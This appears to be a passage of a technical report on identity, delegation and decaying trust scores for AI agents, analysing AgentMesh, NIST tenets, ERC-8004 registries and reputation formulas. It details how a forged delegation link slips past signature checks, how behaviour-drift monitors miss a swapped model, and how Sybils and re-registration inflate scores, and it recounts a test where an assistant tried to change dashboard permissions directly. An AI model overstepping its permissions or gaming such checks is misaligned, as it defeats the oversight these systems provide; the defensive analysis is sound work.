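The repository now checks the forged chain. The permission passed to E appears in its parent's stated list, the previous hash is correct, and the depth is right. T1 is the child in the first link and the parent in the second, as required. The chain has two links, within the default limit of five. The attacker can calculate all the necessary hashes because hashing requires no secret.

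Only the signature is wrong, and the repository may never check it. Under the AgentMesh draft, the software skips the signature check, without failing the chain, if it has no record of the parent's identity. T1 is a helper that exists for a few minutes, so the repository may well have no record of it. In that case, the chain passes and E can change the payment code.

The forged link has a second fault that a signature check wouldn't catch. It lists permission for T1 to change the payment code, but W1 never gave T1 that permission. An attacker who hijacked T1 could sign the false link with T1's real key. The draft has a general rule that permissions must never widen, but its five detailed rules compare only the two lists within a link. A programmer has to add the comparison with the previous link.

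AgentMesh's registry has a separate check that would stop this forgery. It traces each agent's registered parents, confirms that they are active and compares their permissions, so it would find that T1 never had "write:payments". However, it doesn't check signatures, so E would pass if the attacker managed to register it as a child of T1 with permission only to read the payment code. The safest approach is to look up every parent's key in the registry, reject the chain if a key is missing or a signature fails, and compare each link with the one before.

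The sponsor's part of the chain is weaker still, because Lena appears as an email address with a list of permissions and the format has no field for her signature. The links also have no expiry date. Eichholtzer recommends that a grant of authority record the people involved, the permitted acts, its period of validity, its current status and whether the holder may pass it on.

The depth limits are also slightly inconsistent. An agent's identity may be up to ten steps from the original agent by default, but a chain may have only five links. A helper six steps down could therefore have a valid identity but no valid chain.

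### Acting for a particular person

A delegation chain can also carry the identity of the person who requested the work, though AgentMesh makes this optional. Thakker recommends it for an agent that does a task for one person. The agent uses its own identity alongside the person's and may do only what both are allowed to. If W1 can change ten repositories and the engineer who asked for help can change three of those, W1 can change only those three while working for her.

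Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test in which someone told an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant's job was to file access requests, but it tried to change the permissions directly. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone gets a program to use its privileges for the wrong party. The article proposes a permission to submit one request for one kind of access to one dashboard, and an unused permission would expire. The existing standard OAuth Token Exchange can record both the agent and the person, and another standard, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a request to a single action.

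### Standards at NIST, the IETF and the ITU

In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking the public how NIST should apply existing identity standards to agents. They asked whether an agent's identity should last or change with each task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware or software. The first phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, so it would help the company more with its own six agents than with strangers' agents.

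The paper drew around 650 responses, most with dozens of pages attached, according to Ryan Galluzzo, who co-wrote it. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, he said that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards, but that more of them preferred to develop existing ones. NIST has decided to look at consumer agents as well as those inside companies.

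On 27 October, NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and a human should be involved when the stakes are higher. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and should record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* reports that one planned demonstration concerns software development, as in the code-review example.

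OAuth's client identifiers don't clearly distinguish a piece of software from one running instance of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the IETF's working groups for OAuth and for workload identity (the identity of running programs) examined this old ambiguity in a joint session at the November meeting in San Francisco. Sharif's proposal defines agent identity as a credential for one specific instance rather than for the software.

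Suppose the company runs five copies of W1 on a busy day and an attacker hijacks one. If the copies share a single software identity, the company has to block all five. With instance identities, it can block only the hijacked copy, but it must issue and withdraw credentials for copies that may last only minutes. If the fault lies in the software, the company also needs to know which copies share it. Flanagan describes a discussion of this choice but reports no decision.

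In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, started a focus group on trust and identity for people and agents, with the backing of 54 governments. The group prepares reports and specifications for other bodies, mainly the ITU's security study group, to turn into standards, but can't issue binding standards itself. It scheduled its first in-person meeting for 30 November and 1 December in Paris, followed by meetings in Geneva in January 2027 and Dubai in May, so binding rules from this work are some time away.

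### The privacy objection

A strong identity for an agent can expose the person who uses it. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight. An airline's website might ordinarily learn that she looked at fares, but the agent's instructions could also reveal that she has a medical condition and a limited budget, and that she is travelling to a job interview she wants to hide from her employer. If several services receive the same identifier, they can combine their information about her, much as advertisers track people across websites.

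AgentMesh would make this easy. An agent keeps the same identifier when its key changes, and the registry can list every agent registered to a given email address. That is useful for auditing W1, which Lena sponsors as part of her job. But a personal agent's sponsor may be the user herself, so anyone with access to the registry could find all her agents. The optional user record passed along a delegation chain can also contain her email address.

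Flanagan replies that a service often needs less information than it could collect. A service can recognise a program as an agent without identifying its user, and can confirm that the agent is authorised to take an action without learning who authorised it. For example, an airline could accept a signed permission to spend up to $400 on one ticket, though it would still need a passenger's name to issue the ticket.

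Giving each service a different identifier for the same person partly solves the privacy problem. OpenID Connect, a login standard on NIST's list for the project, already lets login providers do this. Two shops then can't match their records by identifier alone, although they could still match them by delivery address or card number. The login provider can also link all of the person's accounts.

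Supporters of strong identity answer that somebody must be able to trace an agent when it causes harm. NIST considers this especially important for payments and health records, where a party must not be able to deny an action later. Flanagan also names liability as perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents. The registry could keep the sponsor's name private and still make tracing possible by disclosing the name only after a complaint or a court order. The public would have to trust whoever runs the registry to refuse other requests and keep the records safe.

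## Computing a trust score that decays

Once the company knows an agent's identity and who answers for it, it can keep a record of the agent's work. It might count a review as good if the approved change causes no fault within a week, and as bad if it does. The hard part of turning that record into a trust score is deciding how much last year's work should count today, because the agent's model or instructions may have changed since.

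### The beta reputation formula

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple method for online marketplaces. If an agent has r good outcomes and s bad ones, its score is

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so an agent with no record scores 1/2, and a single good review raises it only to 2/3. An agent with seven good outcomes and one bad one scores 8/10, or 0.8. W5, which broke a test in 15 of its last 50 changes, scores 36/52, or 0.69.

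The result is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each success rate is, given the record. More evidence makes the curve narrower. A newcomer and an agent with 100 good and 100 bad outcomes both score 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.29 for the newcomer and 0.035 for the other agent. The company should therefore store the counts of good and bad outcomes along with the score.

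The counts don't have to be whole numbers. A review that catches one of two bugs can add 0.5 to each count, and a review of the payment code can count five times as much as a review of a page layout. Jøsang and Ismail add up the counts from different raters, assuming the ratings are independent. R1 and R2 run on the same model, so two good ratings from them are probably worth less than two from unrelated reviewers.

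### The forgetting factor

The formula treats an outcome from last year exactly like one from this morning. To correct this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply both counts by a forgetting factor between 0 and 1 before adding each new outcome. With a factor f, a good outcome changes the counts as follows:

new r = f × old r + 1

new s = f × old s

A bad outcome adds the 1 to s instead. With a factor of 0.9, an outcome ten interactions old counts 0.35 times as much as a new one. With 0.99, it counts 0.90 times as much.

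Suppose R3 has completed 200 good reviews in a row and then fails three times.

| | Factor 0.9 | Factor 0.99 | No forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 200 good reviews | 0.917 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| After one failure | 0.833 | 0.977 | 0.990 |
| After two failures | 0.758 | 0.966 | 0.985 |
| After three failures | 0.691 | 0.955 | 0.980 |
| Failures in a row needed to fall below 0.7 | 3 | 31 | 86 |

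With 0.9, R3's good count can't rise above 10, because at that level the multiplication removes as much as each new success adds. The three failures reduce it to 7.29. The failures themselves count for 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which makes 2.71:

(7.29 + 1) / (7.29 + 2.71 + 2) = 0.69

If R3's owner had quietly replaced its model with one that fails every time, a forgetting factor of 0.9 would let the company notice after three reviews. Without forgetting, R3 could make 86 mistakes before its score fell below 0.7.

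Fast forgetting also lets an agent's score recover quickly after failures. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, R3 needs only 25 good reviews to raise its score from 0.69 back to 0.9. Without forgetting, it would need another 603 good reviews to return to 0.995. With the 0.9 factor, an agent that repeatedly fails three reviews and then completes 25 good ones would score just under 0.9 before each new run of failures, although it fails more than a tenth of its reviews.

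A low factor also limits how much the company can learn. ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) show in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* that forgetting can make strong certainty impossible. With a factor of 0.9, all the evidence together never counts for more than ten fresh outcomes, so the company is hardly more certain after a thousand good reviews than after thirty.

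Agents with very different histories can also have the same score. R3 now scores 0.69, the same as W5 does without forgetting. W5 has been unreliable for 50 changes, while R3 was perfect until today and may have a new fault that somebody could find and fix.

### Old evidence and idle agents

"Decay" can refer to two different rules. One discounts old evidence, as the forgetting factor does. The other lowers the score of an agent that has been idle for a while. A forgetting factor that applies once per interaction does not change an idle agent's score.

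A company could apply the factor once a day instead. Both counts then shrink while the agent is idle, and its score drifts towards 0.5, the same as an unknown agent's. An agent with 18 good outcomes and 2 bad ones starts at 0.86 and falls to 0.70 once both counts have shrunk to a tenth. An agent with 2 good outcomes and 18 bad ones rises from 0.14 to 0.30 over the same period, so a bad agent can improve its score by waiting. A penalty for idleness avoids this, but it also lowers a good agent's score, even though idleness isn't evidence of bad work.

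Silence can be a warning sign when an agent is supposed to run all the time. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes that every agent broadcast a signed message at least every two minutes to show that it is still running. If an agent stays silent for five minutes, the others immediately class it as suspect, though it can recover as soon as it sends another valid message. This rule might suit a payment agent that runs constantly, but it would make little sense for R4 if the company uses it once a week.

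### One idle agent under four rules

Proposed penalties for inactivity vary widely. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies exponential decay to the trust scores of skills, the add-on tools that agents install. After t days without an update, a skill's score is its old score times e^(−0.01t), so it halves about every 69 days. An update resets t to zero and triggers a new assessment.

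An inverse rule divides the old score by 1 + t/30 after t days, which halves it at 30 days. According to Microsoft's May draft, AgentMesh subtracts 2 points out of 1,000 for every hour since the last positive signal, down to a floor of 100. For agents that spend money, Sharif (2026) proposes stepped deductions in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*: 10 points out of 100 after 30 idle days, 20 after 60 and 30 after 90.

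Suppose R3 has a score of 0.85 when its firm switches it off. The table puts all four rules on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Days idle | Exponential | Inverse | AgentMesh, linear | Sharif, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 60 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| 90 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
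| 365 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

R3 falls below 0.5 after about a week under AgentMesh's rule, three weeks under the inverse rule and 53 days under the exponential rule. It never falls below 0.5 under Sharif's rule. The inverse rule gives a lower score than the exponential rule for nearly seven months, then a higher one because its curve flattens out.

AgentMesh's decay rate seems far too high for ordinary working hours. If R3 finishes its last good review at six on Friday evening and starts again at nine on Monday morning, it loses 126 points. A positive signal adds 5 points by default, so R3 needs 26 signals to recover from one weekend. An agent exactly at the 500-point threshold for acting drops below it within its first idle hour. To keep its score steady, an agent would need a positive signal every two and a half hours, day and night.

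Sharif's stepped penalty disappears when the agent resumes activity, so somebody who takes over a dormant agent may face the lower limit for only one transaction. The 90-day penalty brings an agent to L0, the level at which it may spend nothing, only if its score started below 50, because L0 covers scores below 20. R3 would land at 55, two levels higher, so the draft's claim that the penalty "effectively drops to L0" does not hold for every agent.

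An operator can also leave the score unchanged and limit how old it may be. Hood's *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (2026) requires every score to include the time it was calculated, and recommends a maximum age of 24 hours for read-only requests, 5 minutes for actions with outside effects and 30 seconds for purchases. These limits prevent an agent from presenting last month's score, but a supplier can still recalculate R3's score every 30 seconds from reviews that are six months old, so the company should also ask for the date of the latest evidence.

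### AgentMesh's five dimensions

AgentMesh scores each agent on five dimensions and bases the total on a weighted average of the five results. A dimension's weight therefore determines how much a complete failure in it can lower the total.

| Dimension | Weight | Total with a zero here and full marks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with policy | 0.25 | 750 |
| Security | 0.25 | 750 |
| Quality of output | 0.20 | 800 |
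| Efficient use of resources | 0.15 | 850 |
| Collaboration with other agents | 0.15 | 850 |

An agent that produces nothing but faulty code could therefore keep a score of 800 as long as it is efficient, polite and secure. An agent with no security at all could score 750. Both scores are above 700, where AgentMesh's "trusted" tier begins.

Even with equal weights, an agent can fail one dimension completely and still get a high score. In Sharif's payment proposal, each of five dimensions counts for 20%, so an agent with a zero in one and full marks in the others scores 80 out of 100, which is enough for the highest spending level. Hood recommends against plain averages for this reason, and suggests that a low result in some dimensions, such as provenance, should dominate the total. The company could follow his advice by setting minimum scores for security and output quality that an agent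 must meet regardless of its total.

Within each dimension, AgentMesh uses an exponential moving average with a factor of 0.1. Each new signal is a number from 0 (bad) to 1 (good), and the update is

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × signal

This is almost the same as the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9, but without the imaginary success and failure. If W1 has a perfect value for output quality and then produces three useless changes, the value falls to 0.9³, or about 0.73. Since output quality has a weight of 0.20, W1's total falls by about 54 points out of 1,000, less than half of what it would lose over a quiet weekend.

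The draft also has rules that change the total directly, including the hourly decay and the 5 points for a positive signal. Software that recalculates the total from the five dimensions will erase these changes unless it stores them separately.

### Spreading penalties to an agent's contacts

When an agent misbehaves, AgentMesh also lowers the scores of agents that have dealt with it. The offender loses its severity, a number that expresses how bad the event was, times 100. A contact loses

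severity × interaction weight × 0.3 × 100 × 0.5^depth

The interaction weight increases with the number of past dealings until there have been 100. Depth is the number of steps from the offender, and the penalty stops after two steps.

Suppose an attacker hijacks W1, the severity is 1, and all the agents in the code-review group have worked together long enough to have the full interaction weight. W1 loses 100 points. The four reviewers are one step away and lose 15 each. The other five writers are two steps away, because they share reviewers with W1, and lose 7.5 each. The nine agents that weren't hijacked lose 97.5 points in total, nearly as much as W1.

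Penalising a reviewer that approved W1's bad code makes some sense, but a penalty for W6, whose only link to W1 is a common reviewer, is harder to justify. The rule also ignores a more important link, the shared model. W2, W3 and W4 run on Model A, as W1 does, so a prompt that fooled W1 may well fool them. W5 and W6 run on Model B and are probably less exposed, but they lose the same 7.5 points. A reviewer also has less reason to report W1 if it will lose 15 points by doing so.

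### The test for sudden behaviour change

An average responds slowly when an agent starts to act differently, so AgentMesh has a separate test for this. It compares the actions of the past hour with those of the past 30 days, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This number measures how surprising the recent mix of actions would be to someone who expected the old mix. For each type of action, let p be its share in the past hour and q its share in the earlier record. Then

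KL = sum of p × ln(p / q)

If the two mixes are identical, the result is 0. AgentMesh raises an alert when it exceeds 0.5.

Suppose R1's actions over the past month were 70% reading code, 25% commenting and 5% approving. In the past hour they were 30%, 20% and 50%. The three terms are

0.3 × ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.25) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = −0.25 − 0.04 + 1.15 = 0.85

AgentMesh would raise an alert. But if 55% of R1's actions in that hour had been reading, 25% commenting and 20% approving, the result would be only 0.14, so R1's share of approvals could quadruple without an alert.

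The test reacts much more strongly to an action that the agent has never taken before. The software can't divide by zero, so it replaces the missing share with one ten-billionth, which makes the ratio enormous. A single action of a new type is then enough to trigger an alert in any hour with about 36 actions or fewer. This helps if W1 tries to create an administrator account, but the company will also get an alert when W1 starts using a new tool it has been given.

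The test can run on as few as five recent actions, and small samples vary a lot by chance. If R1 keeps to its usual mix but takes only five actions in an hour, there is about a 5% chance of a false alert. An agent that works eight such hours a day would trigger a false alert roughly every two and a half days. The company could make false alerts less frequent by requiring more actions before the test runs, but it would then take longer to detect a real change.

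The test counts actions by type and ignores their content. If R4's supplier replaces its model with a careless one that reads, comments and approves at the usual rate, KL stays near zero. An alert also doesn't change the score by itself. An operator can attach a program that responds to it, but the draft requires AgentMesh to silently ignore any failure of that program. A company that relies on these alerts should keep its own log of them and check regularly that the program still runs.

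### How to choose a half-life

A half-life is easier to discuss than a forgetting factor. It is the number of interactions after which an outcome counts half as much as a new one:

half-life = ln 2 / −ln f

A factor of 0.9 gives a half-life of 6.6 interactions, and 0.99 gives 69. The half-life in days depends on how often the agent acts. If W1 makes 50 changes a day, a factor of 0.9 halves the weight of a mistake in about an hour of an eight-hour day. If R4 does one review a week, the same halving takes more than six weeks.

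A rule of thumb that ElSalamouny and colleagues quote from Buchegger and Le Boudec sets the decay factor at 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of interactions over which the agent's behaviour stays the same. The rule includes no method for estimating m, and ElSalamouny and colleagues found no basis in the literature as of 2009 for calling any particular factor sensible.

To study the choice, they modelled an agent that switches at random between hidden states, each with its own success rate. Observers see only the outcomes. In their example, the agent has four states, with success rates of 100%, 70%, 30% and 0%. They derived a formula for the average squared gap between the agent's score and its true chance of success on the next interaction. The table applies that formula to their example and gives the square root of the result as a typical error.

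| Average number of interactions before a switch | Best factor | Error with the best factor | Error with 0.9 | Error with 0.99 | Error with no forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The best memory is much shorter than the time between switches. For an agent that switches every 100 interactions, the best factor is 0.87, which corresponds to an m of about 8. Setting m to 100 gives a factor of 0.99 and doubles the error, because the score spends too long mixing the old state with the new one. These figures are for an agent whose states differ drastically. If an agent's success rate only moves between 95% and 90%, the company needs many more outcomes to see the difference, and a longer memory works better.

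In the same example, when the agent is more likely to switch than to stay as it is, the best policy is to forget nothing and use the long-run average. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that decay makes sense only for agents that change fairly rarely, and that the result remains very sensitive to the decay factor.

The company also has to check that good agents can reach the score it requires. With a factor of 0.9, no agent can score above 0.917, so requiring 0.95 would permanently exclude every agent. Reaching 0.95 requires a factor above 0.944, which means a half-life of at least 12 interactions.

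To choose a decay factor, the company can take R3's last 1,000 reviews, calculate the score before each one with several factors, and compare it with the outcome. If the score was 0.9 and the review was good, the squared error is 0.01. If the review was bad, it is 0.81. The factor with the lowest average error would have predicted R3's work best. But if only 2% of the reviews were bad, the comparison depends on only 20 bad reviews, and small differences between factors will mean little.

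When a supplier announces a new model, or attestation shows a new version of W5's software, the company knows that the old evidence has lost much of its value. It can cut the counts at once, without waiting for failures to trigger a statistical rule. The cut should not raise the score, or an agent with a bad record could raise its score by installing an update.

Whether to lower an idle agent's score is a separate decision. An agent with the same model, software and key doesn't become less competent through disuse, though its software may have missed security fixes. The company would learn more from a fresh attestation and a small test job when the agent returns than from a score that has been falling since its last task.

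### Whether anyone has tested the settings

No one appears to have validated a published decay setting on records of working AI agents. Jøsang and Ismail illustrated their factors with invented sequences of ratings, and ElSalamouny and colleagues worked with a mathematical model. Microsoft gives no data to support AgentMesh's 2 points an hour, its moving-average factor or its KL threshold. Bhardwaj justifies the exponential rate with research on open-source packages, which were more likely to contain unpatched vulnerabilities after three to six months of neglect. That is a reasonable argument for distrusting an old tool but doesn't show that an idle agent's reviews get worse by 1% a day.

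Sharif offers no measurements for the 30-day steps. Hood leaves the formula to whoever issues the score and lists calculating an agent's behavioural history as future work. Pelto discusses the problem most openly, calling it the "calibration gap". Pelto's draft requires an operator without a tested baseline to disclose this and to present its results as signs of unusual behaviour, not as verdicts about a threat. A company that runs AgentMesh on its default settings would do well to put the same notice next to every score.

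## How trust scores are gamed, and what limits it

A decay factor fitted to real records would still depend on honest ratings and on a bad record staying with the agent that earned it. An owner can inflate an agent's score with ratings from allies or invented identities, or drop a bad record by registering the agent under a new name. The owner can also have the agent behave well until a job is worth cheating on.

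### Allied agents and invented ones

Under the beta formula, W5 scores 36/52, or 0.69. Suppose the company also counts ratings from other agents, and W6, which belongs to the same outside firm as W5, sends 100 good ratings of W5. W5's score rises to 136/152, or 0.89. W5 can do the same for W6, so both scores can rise without either agent improving its code.

The company could limit how much any one rater counts. If it counts only five of W6's ratings, W5 gets 41/57, or 0.72. AgentMesh sets no such limit. Microsoft's draft requires each signal to include its source, but a single source may send any number of signals. If an operator accepts signals from other agents, 40 positive ones raise an agent's score from 500 into the "trusted" tier.

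A Sybil attack gets around a per-rater limit. The firm registers 20 agents that do no work, and each sends five good ratings for W5, which brings W5's trust score back to 0.89. AgentMesh accepts any sponsor address with an "@" in it, so a short script could create all 20 agents.

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric scoring rule makes extra identities useless. A rule is symmetric, as Traupman explains, if relabeling the agents doesn't change their scores. The beta formula is symmetric because it counts a rating the same way whoever sent it. An attacker could exploit a symmetric rule by building a replica of the whole network out of invented agents, with the same ratings among them. Each copy would get the same score as its original, so the attacker would own an agent with the top score.

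Cheng and Friedman found that some asymmetric rules resist the attack, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021). An asymmetric rule can measure trust from a chosen starting point, such as the company. Suppose trust flows from the company along ratings like water through pipes, and the only pipe leading to W5 has a capacity of 0.2. W5 can attach a thousand invented agents behind itself, but none can receive more than 0.2.

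### EigenTrust on four agents

EigenTrust is the best-known rule of this general kind. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed it in 2003 to reduce downloads of fake files in file-sharing networks. It works in four steps.

1. Each agent subtracts its bad dealings with every other agent from its good ones, and counts a negative result as zero.
2. It divides these numbers by their total, so that the ratings it gives add up to 1. An agent that rates only one other gives it a rating of 1, whether it sent one good report or a hundred.
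3. The software multiplies each agent's ratings by that agent's own score and adds up what every agent receives. Praise from a highly trusted agent therefore counts for more.
4. A fixed share of all trust, a, goes back to a few agents that the operator trusted from the start. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until the scores settle.

In symbols, with p for an agent's share of the starting trust:

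new score of j = (1 − a) × sum over i of (score of i × i's rating of j) + a × p of j

Traupman describes the scoring as a random walk. A walker follows ratings from agent to agent and, at each step, jumps back to a trusted agent with probability a. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent.

Suppose R1 is the only agent trusted from the start, and a is 0.2. R1 has had eight more good dealings than bad ones with R4, and two more with W5, so it rates R4 0.8 and W5 0.2. R4 rates only R1. W5 and W6 rate only each other.

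| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| R4 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| W5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| W6 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Without step 4, trust that reached W5 and W6 would never leave. If all four agents started with equal scores, the pair would hold about 95% of the trust after 20 rounds and eventually all of it. With step 4, the pair ends up with 33%.

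That is still a lot for two agents with one weak recommendation between them. EigenTrust treats an agent that rates nobody as if it rated the trusted starters. If W5 and W6 had rated nobody, W5 would have scored 0.09 and W6 zero. W5 can therefore double its score by inventing W6, so a trusted starting point alone doesn't make a rule immune to Sybils, though it does limit the gain. Trust that enters the pair circulates for an average of 1/a rounds, or five here, so the pair can hold at most five times what outsiders give it in a round. If R1 withdrew its rating of W5, both would fall to zero.

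The scores depend most on which agents the operator trusts at the start. If the operator had started with W5 instead of R1, W5 would score 0.56, W6 would score 0.44, and R1 and R4 would score 0. The company can name its own reviewers as the starting agents, but in an open market every participant would like to be one, and nobody has the authority to choose.

### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

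The ERC-8004 registries let anyone join and rate agents. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation event on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the launch in late January and early February to 13 May 2026. They also collected the files that agents and reviewers had linked to, and data on transaction fees and payments. The data cover 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. The third registry, for independent validation, was not yet running on any of the three chains.

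| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback without proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
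| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing the flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the registered agents, or 7%, have a valid registration file that lists at least one service. The number of working agents is probably lower, because a listed service may not respond. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a registration file. Owners who add one later nearly always do so within a day, so most agents without a link will probably never get one.

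Ownership is very concentrated on Ethereum and Base, partly because a few wallets register agents in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created almost half of all agents. Some of these wallets have an innocent explanation. For example, an account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them on to separate addresses. Ownership looks much more even on BSC, but that doesn't mean the agents there are independent. Across the three chains, the 50 most common descriptions cover 77% of the 98,702 agents that have a usable one.

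Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for relying on a score, and the average rating in these registries meets none of them. The ratings should measure the same thing, but one field holds star ratings, percentages, yes-or-no answers and dollar revenue. Even ratings labelled "review" mix a five-point scale with a 100-point one.

A few dishonest ratings shouldn't be able to move the score wherever they like. In the registries, one can. To move an agent with n ratings and an average of m to a target t, an attacker submits a single rating of

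(n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-reviewed agent has 1,552 ratings that average 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero, and the contract accepts far larger numbers. If the registry limited ratings to the range from 0 to 100, an attacker would need several ratings to change an average much. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more at 100 to reach 90. But the typical agent has so few ratings that a single rating of 100 is enough.

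Ratings should also come from real dealings, but almost none carry evidence of one. Reviewers may not have bothered to attach it, so Xiong and colleagues checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of payment that agents use there, and found that only 6.2% had.

Cheating should cost more than it can earn. On Base, a rating costs about a quarter of a cent, while the median agent whose payments could be identified in the study had received 70 cents, 259 times as much. Both sums are tiny, and the study doesn't establish whether anyone has lost money to a manipulated score.

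The Sybil figures need more caution than the rest. The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can open a second wallet and rate from there. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source, directly or through a chain of other wallets. These reviewers may still have different owners, since a platform may pay the first fees for many separate customers. However, members of the largest groups work through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels, which supports the suspicion of common ownership.

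Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BSC. Most agents with flagged reviews on BSC and Base had no other reviews, so there was no score to compare against.

ERC-8004's designers warn in the specification that the plain average is open to Sybil attacks, and they never presented it as a trust score. They leave filtering to separate services that rate the reviewers, but those services hardly exist yet. Xiong and colleagues recommend changes to the registry itself, including a fixed scale for each label, a median in place of the average, and a cap on the influence of each group of wallets that share a funder. They haven't tested these changes against attackers who adapt.

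### Re-registration

Suppose W6 has a score of 320 in AgentMesh after a series of bad changes. That is below 400, the draft's suggested threshold for closer monitoring, and well below the 500 it needs to act normally. Its firm generates a new key pair and registers a new root identity, which has no parent agent and no link to the old identifier. The new identity starts at 500, so W6 gains 180 points, as many as it would earn from 36 positive signals.

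An agent can avoid the part of any penalty that would take its score below 500 by re-registering, because new registrations start at 500. An agent at 560 that commits a serious offence drops 100 points to 460, but it can re-register at 500 and lose only 60. An agent that has just joined can re-register after an offence and lose no points.

One AgentMesh defence is a trust ceiling, the highest score an agent may reach. A parent agent can set one when it creates a child, and the child's ceiling can't be higher than the parent's. A new root identity has no parent, so this rule doesn't affect it. The draft also lets an operator set a ceiling in the software's configuration, but doesn't require one.

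Even for child agents, the rule fails to meet the draft's stated aim of stopping an agent from creating helpers with better scores than its own. It limits the child by the parent's ceiling and ignores the parent's current score, so if W6 has a score of 320 and no ceiling, it can create a child that starts at 500.

The sponsor's email address could link W6's identities, but the firm can supply a different one. Friedman and Resnick (2001) described the same gap at eBay in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. A seller's feedback carried over when the seller changed names, but anyone could open a free email account and register again.

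They used a simple game to work out how much a community loses when its members can easily take new names. In each round, players meet in random pairs. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. A player who cheats a cooperative partner earns 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, a share α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

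Cooperation lasts when names are permanent, because the others can punish a cheater in the next round. But if agents can change names freely, a cheater can take 2 points and return as a newcomer. If everyone treats newcomers well, agents do better by cheating in every round.

Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. Veterans cheat newcomers with some probability q, and newcomers put up with it. A veteran who starts over then risks earning −1 where it would have earned 1, and gives up its own chance to collect dues. In a large group, this costs q × (2 − α) points on average. Since cheating gains 1 point, and the cheat stays in the game long enough to pay with probability 1 − α, the dues deter cheating if

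q ≥ 1 / ((1 − α) × (2 − α))

If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), veterans have to cheat newcomers 58% of the time, and the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players sometimes make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better. Distrusting newcomers only after somebody has cheated would help little in a large group, because somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

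Their result means that AgentMesh's starting score of 500 is too high for an agent nobody can vouch for. Even an honest newcomer has to start with a score low enough that a misbehaving agent wouldn't want to go back to it.

### Cheap jobs before an expensive one

R4's supplier could also keep its name and earn its score honestly for a while. Suppose the supplier has R4 check 98 page layouts, at $2 per layout, and R4 makes no mistakes. It now scores 99/100, and the company gives it a change to the payment code to check. An attacker who stands to gain $50,000 if R4 lets one flaw through would readily repay the $196 the supplier spent building the record. Even after that miss is counted, R4 scores 99/101, or 0.98.

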